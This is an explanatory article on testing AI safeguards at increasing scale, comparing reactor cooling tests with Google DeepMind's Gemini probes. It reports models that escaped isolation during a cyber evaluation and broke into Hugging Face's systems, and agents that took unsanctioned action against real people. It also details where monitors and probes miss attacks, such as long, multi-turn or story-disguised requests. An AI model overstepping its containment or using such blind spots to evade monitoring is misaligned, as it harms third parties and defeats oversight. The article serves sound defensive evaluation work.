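# Testing AI safeguards at increasing scale before relying on them

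## What AI safeguards are and why they are tested in stages

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. Most safeguards apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers most want to prevent severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or damage a model does on its own while working with little supervision.

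No single safeguard has proved dependable enough, so developers combine several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. It also warns that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Much of the evidence comes from tests, and developers usually begin with small ones, as reactor engineers did decades earlier when testing emergency cooling.

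### The kinds of safeguard

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, such as a user asking how to read a partner's private messages. The developer has the model imitate written refusals, or rewards it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls such training the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of leading developers, explains that training changes surface behaviour but leaves the model's abilities in place, that a few dozen harmful examples in later training sometimes undo it, and that users find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get round it. Developers who overcorrect end up with a model that refuses ordinary medical questions.

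A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. If a shop's chatbot drafts a reply that contains instructions for a pipe bomb, a classifier that reads the draft can block it. Developers can make a classifier quickly by asking an existing language model, "Does this text contain harmful content?" Training a dedicated model takes longer, but that model costs less to run on large volumes of text.

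Probes are very small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they guard, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, for example, the probe turns the activations for that question into a score. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no delay. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model version, and that probes may perform poorly on the more complex examples found in real use.

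A monitor reviews what a model says or does, either as it happens or afterward, and can raise an alarm or intervene. For example, if a programmer leaves a coding assistant running overnight, a monitor can read the log and flag the point where the assistant deleted a backup that nobody had asked it to touch. Monitors often contain classifiers and probes, so the categories overlap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several levels. Activation classifiers check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more computing power. The system pages staff about the most serious alerts. OpenAI estimates that the monitor uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

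A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. If a coding assistant tests its program on a sealed copy of a project, a faulty delete command destroys only the copy. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and how the company tests their boundaries by having its own strongest models attack them.

Account-level enforcement acts on the user, so a person who keeps trying to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot may lose their account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that lists blocking such users as one use of classifiers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, uses the broader term "access safeguards" for measures that keep dangerous users out of the system entirely. AISI's *Principles for safeguard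 evaluation* distinguishes these from system safeguards, which have to work on someone who already has access.

### Four stages of testing

An isolated test runs one safeguard alone on a fixed, labelled set of examples. It shows where the safeguard is weak early enough to fix it, and lets a developer compare two versions on the same examples. It is easy to run because the examples already exist, and a wrong answer harms nobody. But it leaves out nearly everything around the safeguard. The examples may also differ from what users send, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, expect benchmark results to overestimate actual safety because nobody can list all harmful intentions in advance and real adversaries can invent attacks that a dataset lacks.

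How monitors are scored also matters, because the usual scores give full credit for an alarm that comes too late. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones well. But when a user spread misuse over many innocent-looking steps, every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm in the useful interval, after the agent had committed to something harmful and before the harm was complete.

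A component test runs the safeguard with the model it guards, but without the rest of the system. The tester can then see which catches matter, since catching a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that monitors caught the requests a model refuses 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as the requests it answers. Testing a monitor without its model therefore overstates what the monitor adds. Karne's main results come from two openly available models, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. A component test requires running the model many times and judging its answers, and it still leaves out the other safeguards.

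That omission is serious because separate error rates don't show whether two safeguards miss the same requests. If a classifier and a probe each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same requests, the second layer adds nothing. Karne compared 21 pairs of monitors and found that in 15 pairs, both monitors missed together more often than they would if their failures were unrelated.

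An integrated test runs all the safeguards together under conditions close to real use. Much of it is red teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the system. The Frontier Model Forum says that such tests can reveal weaknesses in combinations of parts that each work properly alone. These tests require skilled attackers, time and a nearly finished product. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, so that the results err on the cautious side. Even so, hired testers have their own incentives and deadlines, and attacks make up much of their traffic but very little of ordinary traffic.

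In a limited deployment, a small, monitored group uses the system for real tasks, and the developer can pause or withdraw access. A rollout might begin with a few outside partners under strict monitoring agreements and widen to verified customers, then researchers, then the public. Some developers start with a shadow deployment, in which the safeguard runs on real traffic and records its decisions, but nobody acts on them. Developers can use real traffic to measure how often the safeguard raises false alarms in practice, which they cannot do in a laboratory, but real people are exposed to whatever the safeguard misses.

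Real use can also involve too few attacks to test whether a safeguard catches them. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a trial from ordinary software security, in which a large company ran a malicious-package detector on 584 software packages used in its products. No attacks on those packages occurred during the trial, so the researchers could count false alarms but could not compute a detection rate.

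### Reliance, and why the order matters

Reliance begins when a decision to train, use or release a model depends on the safeguard working, which can happen well before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. For a model at the "Critical" level, it requires them during development as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. By November, *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough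 for a stated use.

Developers first test safeguards where a failure would do little harm. If a classifier misses a weapons question in a fixed test set, an engineer sees a wrong label, but the same mistake after release gives someone the answer. OpenAI followed this logic in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller runs to check its safeguards, among other things. The company now evaluates models and safeguards at each stage, from sandboxed research to employee use to release, and requires a safety review between stages, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

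Late-stage tests can themselves cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation for which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. AISI has also disclosed an incident in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A realistic test of a capable agent gives it working tools and something to attack, so the agent can cause harm outside the test if the containment fails.

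One objection to testing safeguards in stages is that if only realistic tests are informative, the early ones may produce little except confidence. An early test is worth running if its result predicts the result of the next one. This has to be checked empirically, and it depends partly on what the tester measured.

### Two error rates and a threshold

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a safeguard lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Classifiers, probes and many monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold the developer picks.

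Suppose a hypothetical monitor scores exchanges from 1 to 10 and is tested on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones. With the threshold at 5, it misses 4 of the harmful exchanges and flags 60 of the harmless ones. With the threshold at 8, it flags only 3 harmless exchanges but misses 25 harmful ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Only a better monitor, or better information for it to read, can reduce both.

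Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies monitors for security-testing agents that must stay within an agreed scope. A miss means the agent has carried out a forbidden action. A false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human for approval, which does little harm until there are so many that the human stops reading carefully. Sensible settings can differ widely, even for the same detector. *One Detector Fits All* ran the malicious-package detector at a false alarm rate of 0.1% for the maintainers of PyPI, the public library of Python software. It accepted 10% for the company, because catching attacks mattered more there and the volume was low. At that rate, the detector produced 46 false alerts, or 1.24 a day.

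A false alarm rate means little without the number of exchanges it applies to. Pramod and colleagues allow their monitors a false alarm rate of up to 10% when they measure detection. That limit works for comparing monitors, but a 10% rate would produce a million false alarms on 10 million harmless exchanges.

### The base rate

The base rate is the share of harmful cases in the traffic a safeguard checks. Test sets usually contain many harmful cases because testers need them to measure misses, but such cases are rare in live traffic. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, both in testing and in use.

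| | Balanced test set | Live traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 1,000 | 9,999,900 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 950 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99.9% | 0.9% |

On the test set, 950 of 951 alarms are correct. In the live traffic of 10 million exchanges, 95 of about 10,095 are correct, fewer than one in a hundred. The proportion falls because exchanges that should raise an alarm are much rarer in live traffic, even though both error rates stay the same.

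The share of alarms that are right is the monitor's precision. If b is the base rate, c the share of harmful cases caught and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

On the balanced set, b is one half, so f is too small relative to c to lower precision much. In the live traffic, b is one in 100,000, and false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would still leave precision just under 1%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. A set of 1,000 harmless examples is far too small to confirm a rate that low. Even a monitor with a true false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise no false alarms on such a set more than a third of the time.

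Real test sets are sometimes smaller still. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) measures unnecessary interruptions on 252 harmless actions in its main test set, so a single false alarm adds 0.4 percentage points to the rate. According to the paper, the measured rate is not the product's total interruption rate.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for a defence against deceptive attacks. Among 100,000 interactions, of which 1% are attacks, the defence stops 900 attacks and wrongly interrupts 990 harmless interactions, so its precision, the share of its interventions that are correct, is 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, precision drops to about 8%, and the defender needs a false alarm rate ten times lower to restore it. ROC AUC, a common summary score for how well a detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, does not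 change. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also notes that testers who deliberately choose difficult harmless cases may measure more false alarms than ordinary traffic would produce, so in practice the error rates can shift along with the base rate.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what follows an alarm. If the safeguard only withholds a reply, one harmless exchange in a thousand loses its reply, which many users would accept. If a person spends three minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews take about 500 hours. Banning accounts automatically would punish up to 10,000 innocent people to catch 95 harmful exchanges.

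The small test in this example measured both error rates accurately, but a developer who expected the same precision at a larger scale would still have been wrong by a factor of a hundred. Real safeguards also face distribution shift, overlapping failures and determined attackers. So the question for each safeguard is what the small test predicted and what happened at the next scale.

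## Reactor emergency cooling: small tests that misled engineers

Reactor engineers faced that question in the 1960s about a safeguard they could not test on a real plant. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes (a loss-of-coolant accident), this heat can melt the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel. An emergency core cooling system injects fresh water to prevent this.

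At first, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, expected the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. But reactors grew, and in October 1967 a task force reported that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on, public safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. Nobody could test that system by breaking the main pipe of a working power station. The AEC had sponsored hundreds of small experiments since the early 1950s, but they gave little guidance on core meltdown.

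### Three kinds of reactor test

In many plants, emergency water enters through pipes near the top of the reactor vessel. It has to fall through the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the barrel around the core, and then rise into the core from below. During the accident, steam rushes up the same gap toward the broken pipe and can carry the water out with it. Engineers call this loss "bypass".

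A separate-effects test studies one such phenomenon in isolation. Hanson, Cartmill and colleagues (1974), in *ECC Performance in the Semiscale Geometry*, describe one from a government test site in Idaho. They ran water down through a plexiglass vessel while air flowed up, and watched how much water got through. Using air instead of steam excluded boiling and condensation, which they then added in tests with steam.

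A component test checks a single piece of equipment, such as a pump or valve, under the conditions it would meet in the plant. An integral test runs a scaled-down model of the whole plant through a simulated accident. The Idaho team's integral rig had a pressure vessel, a pump, a steam generator, an injection system and a section of pipe built to rupture.

Separate-effects tests are easier to interpret than integral tests because they leave so much out. Integral tests can reveal interactions nobody thought to look for, but engineers then have to work out whether a surprising result would also occur in a real plant or was caused by the scale model.

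### The Semiscale results and the hearings

The AEC got such a result in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971 from Semiscale, a small rig its researchers were running to help design a larger test reactor. The simulated core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers heated the core electrically, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water left through the break without reaching the core.

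The rig's operators knew it was a poor copy of a power reactor. The *Semiscale blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) project test report* on one injection experiment, Test 845, describes the differences from a large reactor as "substantial and significant". The AEC still could not dismiss the result, because its methods for predicting such accidents had not predicted it. According to *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*, a short account by the Idaho National Laboratory, engineers lowered their estimates of the safety margins.

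The AEC first tried to keep the results from the public and even the congressional committee that oversaw it. On 29 June 1971 it published interim criteria for emergency cooling. These in effect limited the heat a reactor could generate, which would force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attacked the criteria as vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. On 30 November the AEC opened a full rule-making proceeding, according to a court decision in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). The public hearing lasted two years, and the AEC announced new requirements in December 1973.

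Under the resulting rules, known as Appendix K, anyone calculating the course of an accident had to treat all the emergency water injected during the bypass period as lost. The plant's analysts had to use calculations and experiments to justify their choice of when that period ended. This was hard because the experiments were all far smaller than a reactor.

### Scaling analysis and scale distortion

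Engineers use scaling analysis to work out what a small model can show about a large plant. They first list the physical processes that matter in one phase of the accident. For bypass, these include steam rising, water falling, steam condensing on the cold water, and water boiling on the hot vessel walls.

They then express the competition between processes as dimensionless ratios, which are numbers without units. If a ratio has the same value in the model and the plant, the two processes balance in the same way in both. Researchers had two candidate ratios for the contest between rising steam and falling water:

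J\* = v √ρ / √(g D Δρ)

K\* = v √ρ / (g σ Δρ)^¼

Here v is the steam's velocity (its volume flow divided by the area of the channel), ρ its density, Δρ the difference in density between water and steam, g the acceleration due to gravity, σ the surface tension of the water, and D the width of the channel. In each theory, steam stops the water from falling once that theory's ratio reaches a critical value. Only J\* depends on the size of the vessel, so the steam velocity needed to hold back the water grows with the square root of the vessel's size if J\* governs the process, but is the same at every size if K\* does.

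The third step is to choose the model's dimensions and operating conditions so that the most important ratios match the plant's. A small model cannot match all of them. Suppose steam in a plant rises at 10 metres per second, and engineers build a model at one twenty-fifth of the plant's length and width, with the same fluids at the same pressure. They must run the steam at 2 metres per second to match J\*, but at 10 metres per second to match K\*.

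Hot walls create another conflict. A cube 10 metres on a side has 600 square metres of wall and holds 1,000 cubic metres, or 0.6 square metres of wall per cubic metre. A cube 1 metre on a side has 6 square metres of wall for 1 cubic metre. The small cube therefore has ten times as much wall for its volume, so if the walls are hot, a much larger share of its water boils.

Such a mismatch is called a scale distortion. Semiscale had one of this size. Hanson and colleagues calculated that its downcomer's surface-to-volume ratio was about ten times that of a power reactor. Water boiled on the hot metal, and the extra steam held back the water above it for long periods.

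Engineers can often reduce one distortion only by accepting another. If they keep a model vessel at full height so that the water column produces the right pressure, but cut the volume to one twenty-first, the vessel's width shrinks by a factor of about 4.6 and the side wall area per unit of volume grows by the same factor.

Last, analysts estimate how much each distortion affects the result and in which direction. They can check these estimates by repeating the experiment at several sizes or with a different layout. In Semiscale's single-loop tests, for example, the rig expelled water that engineers injected directly into the bottom of the vessel. When Hanson and colleagues injected water the same way in a rig with a more complete set of pipes, it stayed at the bottom.

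### Two theories the small tests could not separate

In the 1970s, researchers at Battelle Columbus Laboratories, the engineering firm Creare and Dartmouth College tested bypass in models at one-thirtieth, one-fifteenth and two-fifteenths of full size. Saul Levine, the NRC's research director, reviewed the work at the end of the decade and explained in *Small Scale ECC Bypass Research Results* that the tests could not settle whether J\* or K\* applied to a reactor. Experiments with air and water favoured J\* in narrow tubes and K\* in tubes wider than 5 to 10 centimetres. In the vessel models, the differences due to size were about as small as the measurement uncertainty.

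The largest of these models was only four times the size of the smallest, and a full-size vessel was seven and a half times the size of the largest. Between the largest model and a full-size vessel, J\* scaling raises the steam velocity needed to hold back the water by a factor of about 2.7, while K\* scaling leaves it unchanged. Levine recommended K\* for licensing because it predicted more bypass and so was more cautious.

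Some evidence already suggested that this was too pessimistic. Hot walls delayed the water for less time in the two-fifteenths model than in the one-fifteenth model, and the delay shrank by even more than J\* predicted. Levine suspected that condensation became more effective in larger vessels. Even calculations that used K\* scaling and assumed no condensation had the water arriving earlier than the licensing calculations of the time did. But he did not think the small tests could justify relaxing the rules, and he looked to a full-scale facility planned in Germany for the answer.

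### LOFT and the full-scale tests

Semiscale's larger successor was the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), a working nuclear reactor in Idaho at about one-fiftieth scale. Planning had begun in the early 1960s, but the AEC diverted money to other reactor projects, and INL recounts that contractors could not find manufacturers to deliver the main pump and heat exchangers on schedule. When LOFT finally produced results, its emergency water worked better than the small models had suggested. Levine compared the cautious K\* model with LOFT and found it too pessimistic. Analysts who later simulated a large pipe break in LOFT with the computer program RELAP5 also calculated too much bypass.

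LOFT was still too small to show how steam and water would spread through a full-size vessel. The German facility, the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF), could show this because its vessel was the size of a large power reactor's. It had no nuclear fuel, so a simulator supplied the steam a core would have produced. According to *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993), a complete plant at full scale would have been too expensive and impractical. Germany, Japan and the United States therefore divided the work. Germany built the full-size vessel, Japan built heated cores at about one-twentieth scale, and the United States supplied instruments and a computer program to connect the results. The programme took about 15 years and cost about $500 million.

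The UPTF tests revealed a pattern that the small models had missed. Water injected through the pipe beside the break mostly went straight out, while water from the two pipes farther away mostly reached the bottom of the vessel. The balance depended on the steam flow:

- Above about 320 kilograms of steam per second, all the water from the near pipe was lost and only part of the water from the far pipes got through.
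- Between 100 and 320 kilograms per second, nearly all the water from the far pipes got through.
- Below 100 kilograms per second, some of the water from the near pipe reached the bottom as well.

Eric Beckjord, who led NRC research when the results came in, compared them with the earlier evidence in *Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*. The table combines his comparison with the original Semiscale result. CCTF is one of the two Japanese heated-core facilities, and K\* and J\* refer to formulas fitted to Creare's tests.

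| Evidence | Size | Result or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Semiscale, 1970–71 | 9-inch core instead of 144 | About 90% of emergency water lost |
| Creare formula with K\* | One-fifth | No water delivered under the conditions of UPTF Test 6 |
| Creare formula with J\* | One-fifth | About a tenth of the delivery measured in UPTF Test 6 |
| CCTF | 1/21 by volume | No refilling until the pressure had fully fallen |
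| LOFT | About 1/50 | Tended to agree with UPTF |
| UPTF | Full | Refilling at about 90% of the injection rate while pressure was still falling |

The two 90% figures measure different things. The Semiscale figure covers all the emergency water, while the UPTF figure is a rate of delivery late in the loss of pressure, when the steam had weakened. In one UPTF run with a steady flow of steam, only 47% of the injected water reached the bottom, so bypass does occur in a full-size reactor. The small tests revealed a real mechanism but greatly overstated how much water it would remove and for how long.

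Larger models were not always better guides, since results from LOFT agreed with those from UPTF but results from the larger CCTF did not. Damerell and Simons found that J\* predicted the full-scale results better than K\*, the ratio the NRC had chosen out of caution. They estimated that because the vessel refilled while the pressure was still falling, the core would have about 10 seconds less to heat up and would be about 100°C cooler when the water reached it.

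The small tests overstated the danger from bypass, and the main harm was unnecessary restrictions on reactors. But the same programme also found an error in the other direction. Later in the accident, as water floods the core, steam sweeps some of it out of the downcomer, and this effect was stronger in larger facilities. Earlier safety analyses had usually assumed that the downcomer stayed full, but Beckjord put the water level about 0.7 metres lower in a typical plant, enough to make the fuel's metal casing about 13°C hotter. The error was small, but it meant engineers could not assume that small tests would always be pessimistic.

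Even UPTF differed from a power reactor. Beckjord estimated that a real vessel's walls would release three to five times as much heat, which would increase bypass slightly. UPTF injected 500 kilograms of water per second through each pipe, compared with 700 to 970 in two American designs, whose higher flow would improve delivery. He expected the two differences to offset each other and considered the results applicable to real plants.

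### From test results to a calculation a regulator can use

No set of tests covers every plant and every possible break, so regulators rely on computer models of the accident, which can be badly wrong. In the UPTF run in which 47% of the water reached the bottom, the American program, TRAC, calculated 24%. A revised version calculated about 47%, and its results across the relevant UPTF tests were within 20% of the measurements. Analysts ran these calculations after the tests, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance. The revised version also needed to divide the vessel into eight sectors around its circumference, because four were too few to reproduce the uneven flow.

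After the NRC revised its rules in 1988, companies could either keep using the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K or calculate the most realistic outcome and state its uncertainty. Companies that chose the second option had to show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the safety limits, according to an NRC guide.

The NRC had already assembled a group to develop a method for doing this. Its members came from the agency, national laboratories and universities, but not from industry, according to slides from the RELAP5/3D Users Seminar (2003). The NRC published the group's method, called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (1989).

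An analyst using CSAU chooses one accident and one plant, then ranks the physical processes by their effect on the result that matters, usually the highest temperature the fuel's casing reaches. The analyst freezes one version of the computer program and checks that it can represent the important processes. The analyst then compares its calculations with separate-effects and integral tests of different sizes to get a range of error for each process, including the error from scale. Finally, the analyst varies the uncertain quantities within those ranges and reports how much the calculated temperature changes.

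The first CSAU study applied this to the older version of TRAC, which had calculated about half the measured water delivery in the UPTF run. Damerell and Simons report that this error raised the calculated peak temperature by no more than 19°C. A large error in one process can therefore have little effect on the outcome, and an analyst has to trace the error through the whole calculation to determine how much it matters.

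Some experts doubted that CSAU measured the uncertainty people cared about. In a comment attached to an advisory committee's letter to the NRC, one of them asked how likely a real accident was to run 100°F hotter than the calculation, and wrote that "CSAU contributes little to it". Comparing a program's results with experiments can measure its errors under the conditions tested, but its errors under other conditions remain unknown.

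The NRC later set out a general process for developing and checking accident models in Regulatory Guide 1.203, which it announced in the Federal Register (2006). A companion plan for NRC reviewers calls for documents on the model, how the developer identified the accident's important features, how the program performed against test data, and how uncertain its results are. After companies objected to repeating the full process for every small change to an approved method, the NRC added a graded approach that requires less work for minor changes. AI safeguards have no established equivalent of the dimensionless ratios that reactor engineers use to relate small tests to full scale.

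## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini: tests on short texts that did not predict long ones

The length of the text an AI safeguard has to check is one kind of scale that is easy to measure. People send Gemini, Google's family of language models, anything from one-line questions to whole software projects of up to about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some probes that caught about nine in ten short attacks missed nearly all the long ones. Another caught every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless long prompts.

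### How a probe works

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes a new list at each of its layers. The Gemini probes use the activations from one layer halfway through the model. The simplest design is the mean-pooled linear probe. It multiplies each number in a token's list by a weight, adds up the products to get a score for that token, and averages the scores over the whole prompt:

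f(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here S is the prompt, n its number of tokens, xⱼ the activations for token j, and w the weights, which are the same for every token. The probe adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number is above the threshold.

To train a probe, the researchers run example attacks and harmless prompts through Gemini, save the activations, and adjust the probe's weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Gemini does not change. The training set had only 3,175 examples, of which 41 were multi-turn attacks, which are spread over several messages.

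The researchers estimate that the best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the same prompts, because the probes reuse activations that Gemini computes anyway.

Other designs differ mainly in how they combine the token scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens should count most. A maximum-based probe uses only the highest score. The researchers' version, MultiMax, has several scorers, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each.

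### From short prompts to a million tokens

The researchers used the probes to guard Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on attacks of under 10,000 tokens, on conversations that became malicious over several turns, and on very long prompts. To make the harmless long prompts, they took real coding questions and added open-source code until each prompt was close to Gemini's limit, with an average length of over 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request before, after or inside a similar amount of code.

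The researchers trained most of the probes without any long text and set the thresholds using only short prompts. They removed long attacks whose underlying request matched one in the training data, which left 436 of 2,147.

The table compares some of the probes with two language models that the researchers prompted to do the same job.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
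|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Windowed-maximum probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

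On short attacks, the best and worst miss rates are only about five percentage points apart. A developer who saw only those results would have had little reason to expect that one attention probe would miss 88% of long attacks and the other 1%. The mean linear probe and the ordinary attention probe raise few false alarms on harmless long prompts only because they flag almost no prompts of that length. Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, so the problem is not limited to probes.

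### Why averages and maximums both fail

Suppose a probe gives each harmless token a score of −1 and each suspicious token a score of +3, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. A prompt of 100 tokens, 50 of them suspicious, averages +1, and the probe flags it. If the same 50 suspicious tokens sit among 100,000, the average is

(50 × 3 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000 = −0.998.

That is almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless text. Each suspicious token would have to score more than 1,999 to bring the average above 0.

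An attention probe delays this dilution but does not prevent it. If it gives each suspicious token 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 suspicious tokens carry over 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but about 7% in the long one, which has many more harmless tokens.

Taking the maximum removes the dilution, since a high score counts in full however much text surrounds it. But every harmless token then has a chance to trigger an alarm by itself. If one harmless token in a million gets a freak score above the threshold, and these spikes occur independently, the chance of a false alarm on a prompt of n tokens is

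1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

For 1,000 tokens this is 0.1%, which would look good in almost any short test. For 900,000 tokens it is about 59%. To keep false alarms at 1% for prompts of that length, the spikes would have to be about 90 times rarer.

Real token scores are not independent, so this calculation cannot predict the rate for an actual probe. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts, while one with fewer heads flagged 7.76%. Results for some of these designs also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the run that did best on the short validation prompts, but another run often did much better on the final tests.

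### Four repairs and the errors that remained

One fix is to average scores over short windows instead of taking the highest score of any single token. The probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. In the example above, with equal weights, a lone spike among nine harmless tokens has to score more than 9 to trigger an alarm, whereas ten suspicious tokens in a row average +3 however long the prompt is. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts, although it had trained only on short ones. The researchers chose it for further experiments after comparing designs on the test data, so these figures may slightly overstate its accuracy.

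The researchers also trained an attention probe directly on long texts. This reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training chips' memory, so the system has to keep moving them in and out.

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It found a probe design that missed 4.76% of the long attacks. The probe was trained only on short texts, which is how the researchers present it, but the scores that guided AlphaEvolve's search included some long prompts. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a design based on short texts alone can work on long ones.

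Finally, the researchers passed uncertain cases to a language model in a setup called a cascade. The probe classifies prompts it scores very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower overall error than either model alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. It helps only when the probe's score falls between those extremes. The averaging probe in the example gave the long attack a score of −0.998, so it would have cleared the prompt without sending it to Flash.

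Even with the length problem fixed, the windowed-maximum probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 13.51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A different probe missed only 5.41%, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The reported false alarm rates are imprecise because they all appear to come from a test set of just 61 conversations, in which each false alarm adds 1.6 percentage points.

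The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise harmful requests inside stories. The windowed-maximum probe missed 42.46% of these and Flash missed 20.65%. The researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes also check only what the user sends, so they cannot flag a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. The work still informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini products.

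### How the weights change the ranking

To compare classifiers that make different kinds of error, the researchers combine the error rates into one score, in which lower is better. The published scores correspond to

(50A + 5M + 2H) / 57.

A is the average false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, short and long. M is the average miss rate over the five sets of attacks. H is the average false alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, these averages are about 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives it a score of 2.04%, the best of the 16 classifiers.

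False alarms on ordinary prompts get by far the largest weight in the score, which is reasonable because attacks are rare. But as a result, some very serious failures barely affect the score. Missing 99.13% of long attacks adds only 1.7 percentage points to the mean linear probe's score, while flagging 82.14% of harmless long prompts adds 36 points to the MultiMax probe's. The ordinary attention probe missed about seven in eight long attacks and still scored slightly better than Flash-Lite.

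The researchers had first given misses a weight of 1. This favoured higher thresholds, which reduced false alarms but let so many attacks through that they raised the weight to 5. The windowed-maximum probe, for example, missed 16.71% of short attacks under the old weights and 8.58% under the new ones.

Fifteen classifiers appear in both rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no threshold to adjust, so its error rates were the same in both, but it ranked eighth under the old weights and first under the new ones. The ordinary attention probe ranked third under the old weights, despite missing 92% of long attacks, and eighth under the new ones. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much harm the developer thinks each kind of error does. A developer who expects long prompts also needs to check the miss rate for those prompts separately.

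### Whether probes and prompted classifiers generalise

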